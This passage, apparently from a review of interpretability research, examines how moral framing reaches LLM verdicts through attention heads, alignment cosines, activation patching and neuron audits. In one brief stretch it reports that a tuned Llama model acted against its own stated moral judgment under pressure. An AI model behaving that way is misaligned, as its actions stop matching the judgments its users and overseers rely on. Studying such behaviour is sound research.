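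The large weight on the first token usually transfers little information. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, so it adds little to the head's output even when heavily weighted. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token also receives no information from other tokens, because it has no earlier tokens to read from. If two tellings begin with the same marker, its value vector is therefore identical in both and cannot carry the framing. That holds even if the sink affects the output, as recent work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026) argues it does.

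How much attention goes to the sink can still change with the framing, because a head's weights compete with each other. The head gives each token a score s and converts the scores into weights:

αⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + …)

Suppose the first token has a score of 4 and three other words have a score of 1 each. The first token gets 87% of the attention and each word gets 4%. If a harsher synonym raises one word's score to 3, that word gets 25%, the first token 68% and the other two words 3% each. Those two words lose about a fifth of their attention even though the head gives them the same scores. Most of the new attention came from the first token, which contributes almost nothing, but a researcher could easily conclude that the harsh wording made the model neglect the other facts.

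### Correlating attention with bias

Some studies also check whether attention varies with the verdict. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a tiny transformer, with about 104,000 parameters, on people's answers to the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas. It has two layers with two attention heads each, and it predicted the human choice 77% of the time. Each input token combines a type of character, such as a doctor or a criminal, with the number of such characters and the group they belong to, so the input contains no sentences.

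For each head, Goel and colleagues calculated an importance score:

I = variance of α × |correlation of α with b|

Here α stands for the head's attention weights and b for the strength of a bias, such as favouring law-abiding people over criminals. A head scores highly if its attention varies a lot and in step with the bias. The highest-scoring head for the bias against criminals was in the first layer (0.011), and the highest-scoring head for the preference for humans over animals was in the second (0.012). Goel and colleagues conclude that the two biases arise at different stages of the computation.

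These scores can't establish that attention patterns explain the shift. Adding a criminal to a scenario may change which tokens one head attends to, while a different head passes on the information that makes the model less likely to spare the criminal's group. The first head's attention would then correlate with the bias even if deleting that head made no difference. The scores also leave out the value vectors, so a head could score high for attending to a token from which it copies almost nothing.

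Goel and colleagues did intervene on another part of their model, switching off 45 of the 256 units in the feed-forward block of the second layer. The model's agreement with a moral score calculated from its own preferences fell from 92.1% to 90.8%, while switching off random groups of the same size had almost no effect. This is causal evidence of a small effect, but it concerns feed-forward units rather than attention. Goel and colleagues also suggest fixing a head's attention weights at chosen values to remove a bias, but they report no test of this.

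The model doesn't take text as input, so its scenarios can't be reworded. The closest equivalent is swapping the order of the two groups, which shouldn't affect its predictions. The trained model's predictions did change with the order, so Goel and colleagues averaged them over both orders. Averaging makes the predictions consistent but doesn't show whether attention caused the original inconsistency.

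### Ten heads that move moral answers

Liga and colleagues offer stronger evidence because they measured attention and intervened on the same heads, in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether the heads that change a moral answer respond to moral content, to judgment by any kind of standard, or only to the word "morally" in the prompt.

To separate these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, where one phrase is better than the other.

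| Kind of pair | Number | Shared words of one example | Better version | Worse version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral | 80 | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | 37 | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | 22 | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Aesthetics | 24 | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
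| Evidence | 24 | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which category each was meant for. A pair stayed in only if at least four of the five picked the intended version as better and at least four recognised the intended type of standard. This left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2, so people can clearly tell the categories apart.

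Each prompt began with two fixed example sentences, about a sunny day and a flat tyre, which encouraged the models to answer with an evaluative word. The models then completed a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". Liga and colleagues scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The model's preference is the score for the better version minus the score for the worse one.

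They had already chosen the ten heads in each model by activation patching on an older set of pairs. They picked the heads whose effect on moral pairs most exceeded their effect on neutral ones, and did not use the 227 new pairs to choose them.

On the new pairs, the ten heads accounted for as large a share of the patching effects when the standard was prudence, manners, taste or evidence as when it was morality. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Liga and colleagues had decided in advance that any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 was too close to 1 to call the heads specifically moral.

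The heads weren't just detecting the word "morally" either, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads. When the prompt ended in "is morally" but lacked the example sentences, the ratio rose to 1.12. Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08, so some prompts produce a small lean towards moral pairs, but it doesn't depend on a moral word. The estimates for single models are less precise. With "morally" and the example sentences, the whole interval fell inside the chosen range in 8 of the 14 models and entirely above it in none.

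The heads even seem to handle evaluations that don't concern anyone's conduct. Their share was about a fifth higher on the pairs about norms than on the descriptive pairs, but the descriptive pairs were all about things, so this difference doesn't by itself show that the heads specialise in judging behaviour. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. In the prompts without "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the pairs about norms. With "morally", it was about halfway between their shares on the norm pairs and the descriptive pairs. Three language models checked the pairs about luck instead of the annotators, so the labels for these pairs are less certain.

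### What the ten heads read

Liga and colleagues also recorded where the heads' attention goes at the final token. The table gives the median across models for the ten heads, with the average head's figure in brackets.

| Part of the prompt | Prompt ends in "is morally" | Prompt ends in "is" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ending itself | 28% (15%) | 19% (8%) |
| The words that differ between the two versions | 4% (2%) | 9% (4%) |

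The ten heads put about twice as much attention as the average head on both parts, but only 25% on the first token, where the average head puts 55%. If we leave out the first token, the ending "is morally" receives about 37% of the remaining attention from the ten heads (28/75) and 33% from the average head (15/45). This calculation is rough because it uses medians over different models, but it suggests that the ten heads stand out largely because they put less attention on the first token, and much less because they put a larger share of the rest on "is morally".

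Attention was also nearly the same for moral pairs and pairs about other norms, differing by at most 2 percentage points for each part of the prompt. This fits the patching results, since a specialised moral circuit might have attended to moral phrases differently.

Most of the heads' attention to the text goes to the ending, but they may still be using information from earlier words. By the layers where these heads operate, the hidden state at "is" can already contain information that earlier heads copied from "mocking" or "comforting". Patching supports this. Replacing the hidden states at the changed words recovered half of the model's preference only in about the first quarter of the layers. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the final token held half of the preference from about two-thirds of the way through the model. In between, much of the relevant information was presumably at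 other tokens, and a plot of the attention weights would not show which word it came from.

Liga and colleagues also estimated where in the prompt the difference between the two versions enters the ten heads. About 30% to 40% of it entered at the changed words, although these received only 4% or 9% of the attention at the final token. The comparison is loose because the estimate relies on a linear approximation that was less accurate in some models. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that words with little attention have little influence.

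Their prompts also include the same phrase with and without "morally", a change that leaves the act the same. Adding the word roughly halved the attention that the ten heads gave to the changed words describing the act, from 9% to 4%. But the models' median preference on moral pairs, such as comforting and mocking, rose from 0.71 to 1.00 on a scale that goes up to 2. It should have fallen if less attention to the act meant less influence on the answer. Some of the increase occurred because "morally" makes the models more likely to answer with an evaluative word. The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of attention, but it shows that attention to the words describing an act is a poor guide to how much the act affects the verdict.

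### Removing the ten heads

Patching shows that the heads can shift an answer, and mean ablation tests whether the models depend on them. The table gives the results for several prompts, with the loss from ablating 20 random sets of ten heads for comparison.

| Prompt | Preference lost, moral pairs | Preference lost, other norms | Loss from random heads | Models in which the loss on moral pairs exceeds every random set's |
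| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples, then "… is morally" | 23% | 28% | 1% | 10 of 14 |
| Examples, then "… is" | 18% | 21% | 1% | 10 of 14 |
| "… is", with no examples | 24% | 22% | 3% | 13 of 14 |
| "… is socially", with no examples | 37% | 35% | 3–4% | 14 of 14 |
| "Is the following good or bad?" | 30% | 35% | 3–4% | 11 of 14 |
| A choice between the two versions | 24% | 21% | 5–7% | 6 of 14 |

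The first two rows use the probability score and the others use different scores, so small differences between rows mean little. Removing the heads consistently harms judgments about tents and hedges about as much as judgments about crying children, which is the main reason to describe the heads as part of a general evaluation circuit. Removing a purely moral circuit would have left the other judgments largely intact, and removing heads that only detect the word "morally" would have had little effect where the word was absent.

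When the answer choices were "Option A" and "Option B" instead of words like "good" or "wrong", the ten heads clearly mattered in fewer than half of the models (last row). These heads may be partly responsible for turning an evaluation into evaluative words. A framing study that found an effect in them would therefore need to check that it also appears with neutral answer labels.

Besides their own sentences, Liga and colleagues tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgments. Half were labeled acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads reduced the average difference in score between the two groups by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

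This is a large effect on how strongly the models separate the scenarios, but the ranking barely changed. In the prompt with "morally", a random acceptable scenario scored higher than a random unacceptable one 90% of the time before the removal and 86% of the time after it. Since the models still ranked most acceptable scenarios above unacceptable ones, other components must account for much of this ability. All of the ETHICS scenarios involve moral judgments, so this test can't show whether the heads are specific to morality.

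When Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' output only at the final token, the models lost 7% of their preference on moral pairs, compared with 23% when they replaced it throughout the prompt. Much of the heads' contribution therefore seems to occur at earlier tokens, but the 28% of attention on "is morally" describes only their attention from the final token.

### Different acts and different tellings

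None of these experiments tests a narrative reframing, because the two versions of each pair describe different acts. Comforting a child is better than mocking one, so a model should judge the two differently. The ten heads help it do so, and a model immune to framing could produce the same results.

Still, framing plausibly uses the same heads, because they respond to differences between good and bad in many domains, and a word like "snitched" both describes and judges Marta's conduct. If the heads respond to loaded wording as they do to other signs that something is bad, copying their outputs from the sympathetic telling into the condemning one should recover a good part of the framing effect. If this recovers no more than copying the outputs of ten random heads, the framing probably affects the verdict through other components.

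Even a large recovery would not show that attention shifted. Copying a head's whole output transfers its attention weights and values together, and testing the hypothesis requires separating them. Jain and Wallace changed attention weights alone, but in small classifiers and without changing the text. Goel and colleagues only propose doing so. None of these studies changed attention weights directly while reframing a moral case, so they leave the attention hypothesis untested.

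A direct test would use two tellings with the same number of tokens, such as versions that differ by a single verb. The experimenter would run the condemning telling with the attention weights from the sympathetic one, leaving the values unchanged, then copy only the values, and then repeat both steps in the other direction. Neutral paraphrases would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in this way. If copying the weights recovered most of the framing effect, the new telling would have worked by redirecting attention. If copying the values did, the model would be attending to much the same positions but getting different information from them because of the harsher word.

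## Where in the network does the framing reach the verdict, and what does instruction tuning change?

Researchers can look for where a framing reaches the verdict without knowing how attention carries it there. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in *Decoded but Unused*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They studied the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and conclude that both represent a story's framing but that it affects the verdict only in the tuned version. Cheung, Maier and Lieder had compared models' answers before and after fine-tuning, but not their internal activity.

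The evidence about the tuned model is fairly good, but it is much weaker on what tuning changed, mainly because the pretrained model may not have been answering the question.

### The same stories before and after tuning

Konrad and colleagues used 50 dilemmas from the manga series Attack on Titan and 50 from Game of Thrones. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract telling of 400 to 900 characters. The team gave both versions of Gemma the same prompts and measured the verdict gap (Yes minus No) at the final token.

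| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift in the verdict gap, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval for the shift | −0.09 to +0.16 | +9.48 to +14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a higher gap after the sympathetic telling | 51% | 83% |
| Best accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Alignment of framing and verdict at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

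In the tuned model, the average gap was about −12 after the condemning tellings, −8 after the abstract ones and +0.1 after the sympathetic ones. A gap of −12 leaves almost no chance of a "Yes", and a gap of +0.1 is close to an even split. The median shift was 6.8, much less than the mean of about 12, so some dilemmas must have shifted by far more than the mean.

The probes were at least 85% accurate at every layer of both versions. After the first layer, the final token has received information from the other words only once, so a probe there probably relies on simple differences in wording, such as whether the narrator says "I". High accuracy in the pretrained model therefore doesn't require a sophisticated representation of moral framing.

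### The angle between the framing and the verdict

A probe can read information that has no influence on the answer, so Konrad and colleagues also measured whether the framing pointed towards an answer. The model computes the logit of each word by multiplying the last hidden state, after rescaling it, with a vector for that word. The verdict gap therefore depends on one direction in the hidden state, the judgment direction:

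d_judge = output vector for "Yes" − output vector for "No"

The framing direction at a given layer is the average difference between the two tellings:

d_frame = average hidden state after sympathetic tellings − average after condemning tellings

The alignment cosine ρ (rho) is the cosine of the angle between these two directions:

ρ = (d_frame · d_judge) / (|d_frame| × |d_judge|)

ρ is 1 when the two directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At a right angle, changing the framing has no direct effect on the verdict gap, however far it moves the hidden state. Suppose the average hidden states for the two tellings are 10 units apart. In the pretrained model at layer 25, the angle is about 88°, so only 0.4 of those units lie along the judgment direction. In the tuned model, the angle is about 72°, so 3.1 units do.

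Two random directions in Gemma's 2,560-dimensional hidden state typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The pretrained model's cosine doesn't rise much above 0.05 at any of its 34 layers. The tuned model's cosine stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, then climbs to 0.31 at layer 25 and falls again.

Konrad and colleagues emphasise that the alignment at layer 25 is 8.4 times larger after tuning. That ratio is fragile because the alignment before tuning is close to chance level, and comparing each version at its own best layer gives a ratio of 6.0. The cosine also measures only direction, while the effect on the verdict also depends on how far apart the hidden states are and on what later layers do with the difference. In the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine reached 0.25, not far below Gemma's, but the verdict gap shifted by only 3.6.

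Konrad and colleagues repeated the measurement with other word pairs. In tuned Gemma, the framing direction also aligned with eight other evaluative pairs. The alignment ranged from 0.29 for lower-case "yes/no" to 0.07 for "justified/unjustified", with "acceptable/unacceptable" at 0.17. For five neutral pairs, such as "cat/dog", it peaked between 0.03 and 0.05. They infer that the framing feeds into evaluation in general. However, among the evaluative pairs, the alignment was strongest for "Yes/No", the words the model answers with, and weakest for "justified/unjustified", even though the moral question was "Are these actions justified?" Much of the alignment may therefore concern the choice of an answer word.

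### Following the difference through the tuned model

The team used activation patching to test whether the model uses the framing, since an angle can't show this. They copied the final token's activations at layer 20 of the tuned model between the two tellings and measured the recovery R, the share of the difference in verdict gap that the copy transferred.

| What they copied at layer 20 | Sympathetic into condemning run | Condemning into sympathetic run |
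| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state before the layer | 0.521 | 0.885 |
| Output of the layer's attention | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Output of the layer's feed-forward block | 0.026 | 0.223 |
| Hidden state after the layer | 0.565 | 0.918 |

Layer 20 contributes little. Its attention output alone recovers 0.135 of the difference, and the hidden state recovers barely more after the layer than before it. Most of the relevant information has already reached the final token through earlier layers, though these results don't show which ones.

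Konrad and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the tuned model's tendency to condemn. A condemning hidden state pushes the verdict in the direction the model already favors, while a sympathetic one pushes against that tendency. The patch also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so attention heads after layer 20 can still read the original story.

These figures cover the 83 dilemmas whose two verdict gaps differed by at least 2. When the team kept only the 65 with a difference of at least 4, recovery fell from 0.521 to 0.234 for the sympathetic state and from 0.885 to 0.787 for the condemning one. If the figures are simple averages, recovery in the 18 excluded dilemmas averaged about 1.6 and 1.2 respectively, which is more than the whole effect. The lower figures are probably more accurate, because small differences can inflate R. They imply that a sympathetic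 hidden state at layer 20 transfers less than a quarter of the effect.

To find the attention heads through which the framing affects the verdict, the team scored each head by how far its output moved along the judgment direction when the telling changed from condemning to sympathetic. Among layers 10 to 25, the five largest scores, positive or negative, were all in layers 23 and 24. The team then replaced the output of selected heads at the final token with each head's average output.

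| Heads they ablated | Remaining shift in the verdict gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.18 |
| The ten that push most towards the usual shift | 5.04 |
| The ten that push most against it | 14.65 |
| Both sets | 7.51 |
| Ten random heads (average of ten draws) | 12.41 |

The top ten heads account for 59% of the shift. Konrad and colleagues chose and tested them on the same 100 dilemmas, which usually exaggerates an effect. But random sets of heads changed the shift so little that selection is unlikely to explain most of the result. It is less clear that these heads specialise in framing. Removing Liga and colleagues' ten heads weakened the models' response to better and worse acts of many kinds, and Konrad and colleagues don't report an equivalent test for theirs.

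They also removed directions from the hidden state. They found the four directions that captured most of the variation in the differences between the tellings of each dilemma. These directions form a rank-4 subspace. The table shows how much of the framing effect disappeared when they removed this subspace, the judgment direction, or four random directions.

| Layer | Judgment direction | Four framing directions | Framing directions without their overlap with the judgment direction | Four random directions (largest of 20 sets) |
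| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 20% | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| 25 | 65% | 99% | 82% | 5% |
| 28 | 81% | 94% | 52% | 29% |

At layer 20, the difference between the tellings lies mostly in directions that the model's output stage doesn't use, so removing the judgment direction has little effect. By layer 28, the difference lies largely along the judgment direction. The ten heads at layers 23 to 25 lie between these two points, so they could perform part of that conversion.

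The random directions are a lenient control, though, because the four directions that best capture the differences between the tellings probably contain far more information of every kind than four random ones. Removing them might also make the model worse at distinguishing a rescue from a murder. Testing the same removal on clearly good and bad acts would show whether it affects framing in particular.

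### Why steering along one direction barely worked

*Decoded but Unused* grew out of an earlier report, *Shingeki no Features*, which tested Gemma 3 4B on 40 Attack on Titan dilemmas. There, a probe could still detect the framing with 80% accuracy after the researchers controlled for writing style, and the framing began to align with the verdict at layer 23. But steering the model along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the difference in verdicts.

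This is consistent with the result for the four directions, because framing may change the hidden state differently in each dilemma. One sympathetic telling may stress a lack of alternatives while another stresses loyalty, so the average change may fit no single dilemma well. Removing four directions can delete most of these different changes, but adding the average pushes every dilemma the same way. The later paper also computes its alignment cosine of 0.31 from an average framing direction, and it doesn't repeat the steering test. The cosine therefore describes the kind of direction that had almost no effect when the researchers added it to the model.

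Steering a model along a direction that is nearly uncorrelated with the verdict can still influence the verdict. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three instruction-tuned models whether an act was acceptable, either given a social rule or considering its outcomes. The direction that distinguished the two questions was almost uncorrelated with the one that distinguished acceptable from unacceptable acts. Yet steering Qwen2.5 7B along the question direction moved the verdict gap by an average of 0.6 to 2.9, depending on the type of case. At a lower strength, it moved the gap by 1.7, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 for two random directions. Later layers can evidently convert a difference with no direct connection to the verdict into a change in the verdict gap.

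Shi's rule questions include a norm that the outcome questions omit, so the two versions differ in content as well as framing. The direction may also depend on particular phrases. On 32 newly written questions, a probe trained on the original wordings was right 59% of the time, while a simple keyword detector was right 75% of the time. Random guessing would score 59% or better about one time in five.

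### The tellings describe different acts

The two complete examples in *Decoded but Unused* suggest that its dilemmas have a similar problem. In Game of Thrones, the servant Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. In the sympathetic telling, he "did not hesitate" and gives his life for a girl he has carried since she was a child. In the condemning telling, the family he served uses him as a tool, and he does not understand what they are asking him to do.

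The question "Are these actions justified?" refers to different actions in the two tellings. A reader would naturally judge Hodor's sacrifice after the sympathetic telling and the family's treatment of him after the condemning one, so answering "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second would be consistent.

The other example concerns a man who unleashes a weapon that crushes most of humanity. The sympathetic telling is his own account, in which the world has agreed to exterminate his people and there is no other way to save them. The condemning telling comes from a refugee boy who dies in the attack and mentions the farmers, children and mothers who die with him. The abstract telling adds that a smaller demonstration of the weapon would have been enough, which contradicts the man's claim that he had no alternative. Any of these facts could change a careful judge's verdict.

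Such differences add context, so the two tellings differ in more than framing. They may also explain why the tuned model judged the sympathetic telling more harshly than the condemning one in 17 dilemmas. In 15 of these, the sympathetic narrator is a wrongdoer, such as an executioner or a war criminal, describing their own crime. Without these 15 dilemmas, the average shift rises to 15.22, and 98% of the remaining shifts are positive.

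Konrad and colleagues conclude from this that the model's sensitivity "tracks the depicted action, not the narrator's stance". That is plausible, but it could also be true of the other dilemmas. If the two tellings depict different actions and the verdict depends on the action, the model is doing roughly what a good judge would do.

The study includes controls for writing style, recognisable terms and tone, but none of them keeps the facts and the judged action the same. In ten dilemmas whose tellings matched in style, length and emotional vocabulary, the shift was still +10.78. In 40 Attack on Titan dilemmas without names or other recognisable terms, it was +6.19, compared with +8.96 in the originals. To check whether the alignment reflects a pleasant or unpleasant tone, the team wrote 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. These had a cosine of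 only 0.02 at layer 25 but peaked at 0.14 at layer 32, so tone seems to align with the answer elsewhere in the network.

### Is the pretrained model answering the question?

Differences in content make the pretrained model's average shift of +0.04 more puzzling. Even a model immune to framing should respond to many of those differences if it understood the stories and expressed its judgment through "Yes" and "No".

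The widths of the published intervals also imply that the shifts for individual dilemmas had a standard deviation of about 0.6 in the pretrained model and 14 in the tuned one. The pretrained model's preference between "Yes" and "No" hardly depended on which version of a dilemma it was given, even though one version might describe heroism and the other cruelty.

One reason may be that a pretrained model only continues text. After a story that ends with a question, a likely continuation is the next paragraph or, as in a school exercise, another question. If "Yes" and "No" are both unlikely, the difference between their scores may have little to do with the story.

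A positive control would test this. The team could ask the pretrained model about one clearly right act and one clearly wrong act, using the same question and answer words. If its answers differed between these acts but not between framings, the framing would be present but unused. If its answers didn't differ between the acts, one could conclude nothing specific about framing from the experiment. Konrad and colleagues report neither such a test nor the total probability the pretrained model gave to "Yes" and "No".

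*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes these checks in a study of whether models act against their own moral judgments under pressure. In the comparison with pretrained models, it counts a model as engaging with the options only if those options receive at least half of the total probability. For each instruction-tuned model, it adds a control that instructs the model to take the wrong action, which shows whether the measurement can detect a violation.

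The format of the prompt can affect even a tuned model's judgments. Developers train chat models with a template that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the template, two of the models switched from leaning slightly towards the wrong action to leaning away from it, even with no pressure in the scenario. Giving a pretrained and a tuned model identical text therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

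A loading error would also produce this pattern. Konrad and colleagues warn that one standard way of loading Gemma 3 gives it a random output layer without warning, which makes the alignment cosine indistinguishable from noise at every layer. A probe would still work because it doesn't use the output layer. They say they loaded every model in a way that avoids this error, and nothing suggests otherwise. But if a pretrained model had passed a simple yes/no test, that would have ruled the error out.

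There is also evidence that pretrained models can give moral answers when the prompt suits them. Liga and colleagues only asked their models to complete a phrase, which pretrained models do naturally, so the evaluation heads affected answers in those models as well as in tuned ones. Across seven pairs of pretrained and tuned models, patching the heads had a total effect that was 13% to 48% smaller after tuning in five pairs and 13% to 20% larger in the other two. Each head's share of the effect changed little. These experiments compared different acts, not different framings, but they make it unlikely that tuning generally creates the connection between moral content and an answer.

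### Beyond one pair of models

Konrad and colleagues tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, including the original Gemma 3 4B, and found a positive shift in all of them. The average shift grew with size in the four Qwen2.5 models, from 7.9 to 17.8, but shrank with size in the three Gemma 2 models, from 13.8 to 5.5. All ten models had a peak alignment cosine above 0.20.

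This replicates the finding that tuned models respond to the tellings, but not the contrast with pretrained models, because nine of the ten models have no pretrained counterpart in the study. The team knew of only one suitable public pair, the pretrained and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also have public pretrained versions.

More pairs would help because "instruction tuning" covers many different procedures. Reblitz-Richardson compared two models tuned from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 weights. Meta's version acted against its own moral judgment under pressure, while Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 tuned with its own data and methods, showed no detectable tendency to do so. Gemma's result may also depend on Google's tuning procedure.

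The claim that tuning left the representation of the framing intact also needs a more direct test. The successful probes show that both versions of Gemma contain information about the framing, but not that they store it the same way. Konrad and colleagues decline to compare directions between the two versions because different models have arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems. That is a good reason not to compare separately trained models, but tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the original directions may largely survive.

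*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes this kind of comparison at 25 stages in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model from Ai2. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text stabilized during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, then rotated them by about 40°, and later tuning barely changed them. After fine-tuning, their cosine with the pretrained directions was 0.757, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions in this model, so much of the original structure clearly remained. The same measurement in Gemma would show whether its framing direction survived tuning.

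Other studies support the view that moral representations form early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that probes of OLMo-2 1B could detect morally loaded words after about 1,000 training steps and moral content that depends on several words together after about 5,000. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined seven model families and found distinct directions for five kinds of moral concern in the pretrained models. Later training strengthened or compressed these directions but did not create them.

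Taken together, the results make it plausible that pretrained models already represent what they need to respond to a framing. Tuning could then have two quite different effects. It might connect the framing in particular to the verdict, or it might simply teach the model to express all its judgments through "Yes" and "No". To tell them apart, an experimenter could compare the framing effect with the model's response to a clear moral difference:

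relative framing effect = shift between two framings / shift between a clearly right and a clearly wrong act

Suppose tuning raises the shift between framings from 0.5 to 5 and the shift between clear cases from 2 to 20. The relative framing effect, which is the first shift divided by the second, stays at 0.25, so the model has become more decisive but no more sensitive to framing. If the shift between clear cases rose only from 2 to 4, the relative effect would grow from 0.25 to 1.25, and tuning would have made framing matter more. For this comparison, the pretrained model would need a few worked examples in its prompt so that "Yes" or "No" becomes a natural continuation.

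### Swapping states between opposite questions

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler change of wording that keeps the facts the same. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A support prompt asked for the correct options, and an elimination prompt asked for the wrong ones. Both prompts determine the same answer, but the models sometimes got a question right with one prompt and wrong with the other.

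The team ended each prompt with a token absent from the models' training data, to collect information about everything before it. The hidden states at this token differed most clearly between the two prompts in the middle layers of Qwen and the second half of GLM. The team then replaced these states in the run on one prompt with those from the other prompt about the same question. Agreement in the table is the number of questions answered correctly after both prompts divided by the number answered correctly after at least one.

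| Model and questions | Accuracy, support prompt | Accuracy, elimination prompt | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 17 English subjects | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
| Qwen, Chinese medical exam | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, 17 English subjects | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, Chinese medical exam | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

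The swaps changed answers, so the hidden states at the added token can influence the output. Replacing those states with zeros or random states changed the responses far more than the swaps did, which indicates that the content of the replacement matters.

The swap probably does not transfer the effect of the wording. If it did, accuracy after each prompt should move towards accuracy after the other, but all eight accuracies after the swap were higher than both original ones. On the medical exam, Qwen scored 77.1% with the support prompt and 74.4% with the elimination prompt, but giving the support run the elimination state raised its score to 80.3%. The swap may combine information from two readings of the question. Exchanging states between two paraphrases of the support prompt would show whether the improvement requires opposite wordings.

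StateSwap has limited bearing on moral judgment. Its English questions include 346 on moral disputes, and the swaps raised accuracy on these by 0.7 to 3.1 points, or about 2 to 11 questions. These questions have official right answers, so they don't measure how a model resolves a dilemma. Both models were already tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show what tuning changed.

StateSwap's two prompts resemble a logical reframing, such as asking whether a model approves or opposes, more than a retelling of a story. In Huang's experiments with such questions, most of the inconsistency came from the answer words. A hidden state could also distinguish StateSwap's prompts just by encoding whether to list the right or the wrong options. A moral version of the experiment could ask whether the model approves of Marta's report in one prompt and whether it opposes the report in the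 other, with neutral labels for the answers. If swapping the hidden states moved each verdict towards the one the model gave to the opposite question, the states would carry at least part of the wording's effect on the verdict.

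## Does the model compute with moral concepts or with the vocabulary of the setting?

Suppose Ivo and Marta work at a football club in one version of the story and at a theatre in another. The false taxi claim and Marta's report stay the same, and the workplace shouldn't affect whether she was right to tell. If the model's verdict changes anyway, words about football or the stage may have activated different parts of the model and led it to a different answer. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose that moral judgment in language models generally works like this. They hypothesize that a prompt's surface vocabulary determines which family of internal features dominates, such as features for medicine, law or sport, and that the model forms its answer within that frame.

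Konrad and colleagues found a framing direction in Gemma, but such a direction could encode either a moral concept or particular words, so finding one doesn't test the hypothesis. The evidence for the hypothesis is observational and mostly supports its less surprising half, that a prompt's words activate neurons that respond to such words.

### An audit of 54 prompts

Dasdan and colleagues recorded which neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were unusually active on 54 moral prompts. They used a tool from the research organisation Transluce to describe each neuron automatically. The tool collects the texts that activate the neuron most, has a language model propose descriptions of what those texts share, and keeps the description that scores best.

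The team counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "harm", "safety" or "fair". They excluded 88 neurons whose descriptions used such a word in an unrelated sense. The tool ranks neurons by their activity relative to an extreme value from each neuron's usual range. A high rank therefore means that a neuron is more active than it usually is, which may have little to do with its influence on the answer.

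The prompts came in four sets. One mixed classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself. Another put the model in a role, such as the captain of a stranded spaceship whose crew could survive only by cannibalism. The other two were variants of the trolley problem, with five lives against one. The first of these kept the people anonymous and varied the means of diverting the trolley, from a lever to a laser sensor, a bribe or a military order. The second always used the lever but varied who the people were, for example members of the user's own faith or convicted criminals.

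| Battery | Prompts | Active neurons with an ethical description | Median position of the first one | Share of the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed questions | 17 | 5.1% | 9 | 10% |
| Role-play | 6 | 5.7% | 9 | 10% |
| Trolley, mechanism varies | 15 | 5.3% | 3 | 21% |
| Trolley, people vary | 16 | 5.3% | 3 | 20% |

The team ran no prompts on non-moral subjects, so the share of about 5% has no baseline. A prompt containing a recipe might produce the same share. The neurons' positions in the lists are easier to interpret. If 5% of the neurons had ethical descriptions and their order were random, the first one would typically appear at about position 13. A median of 9 is a little earlier than that, and a median of 3 is clearly earlier. Neurons with ethical descriptions are therefore overrepresented at the top of the trolley lists, even though most of the top ten have other descriptions.

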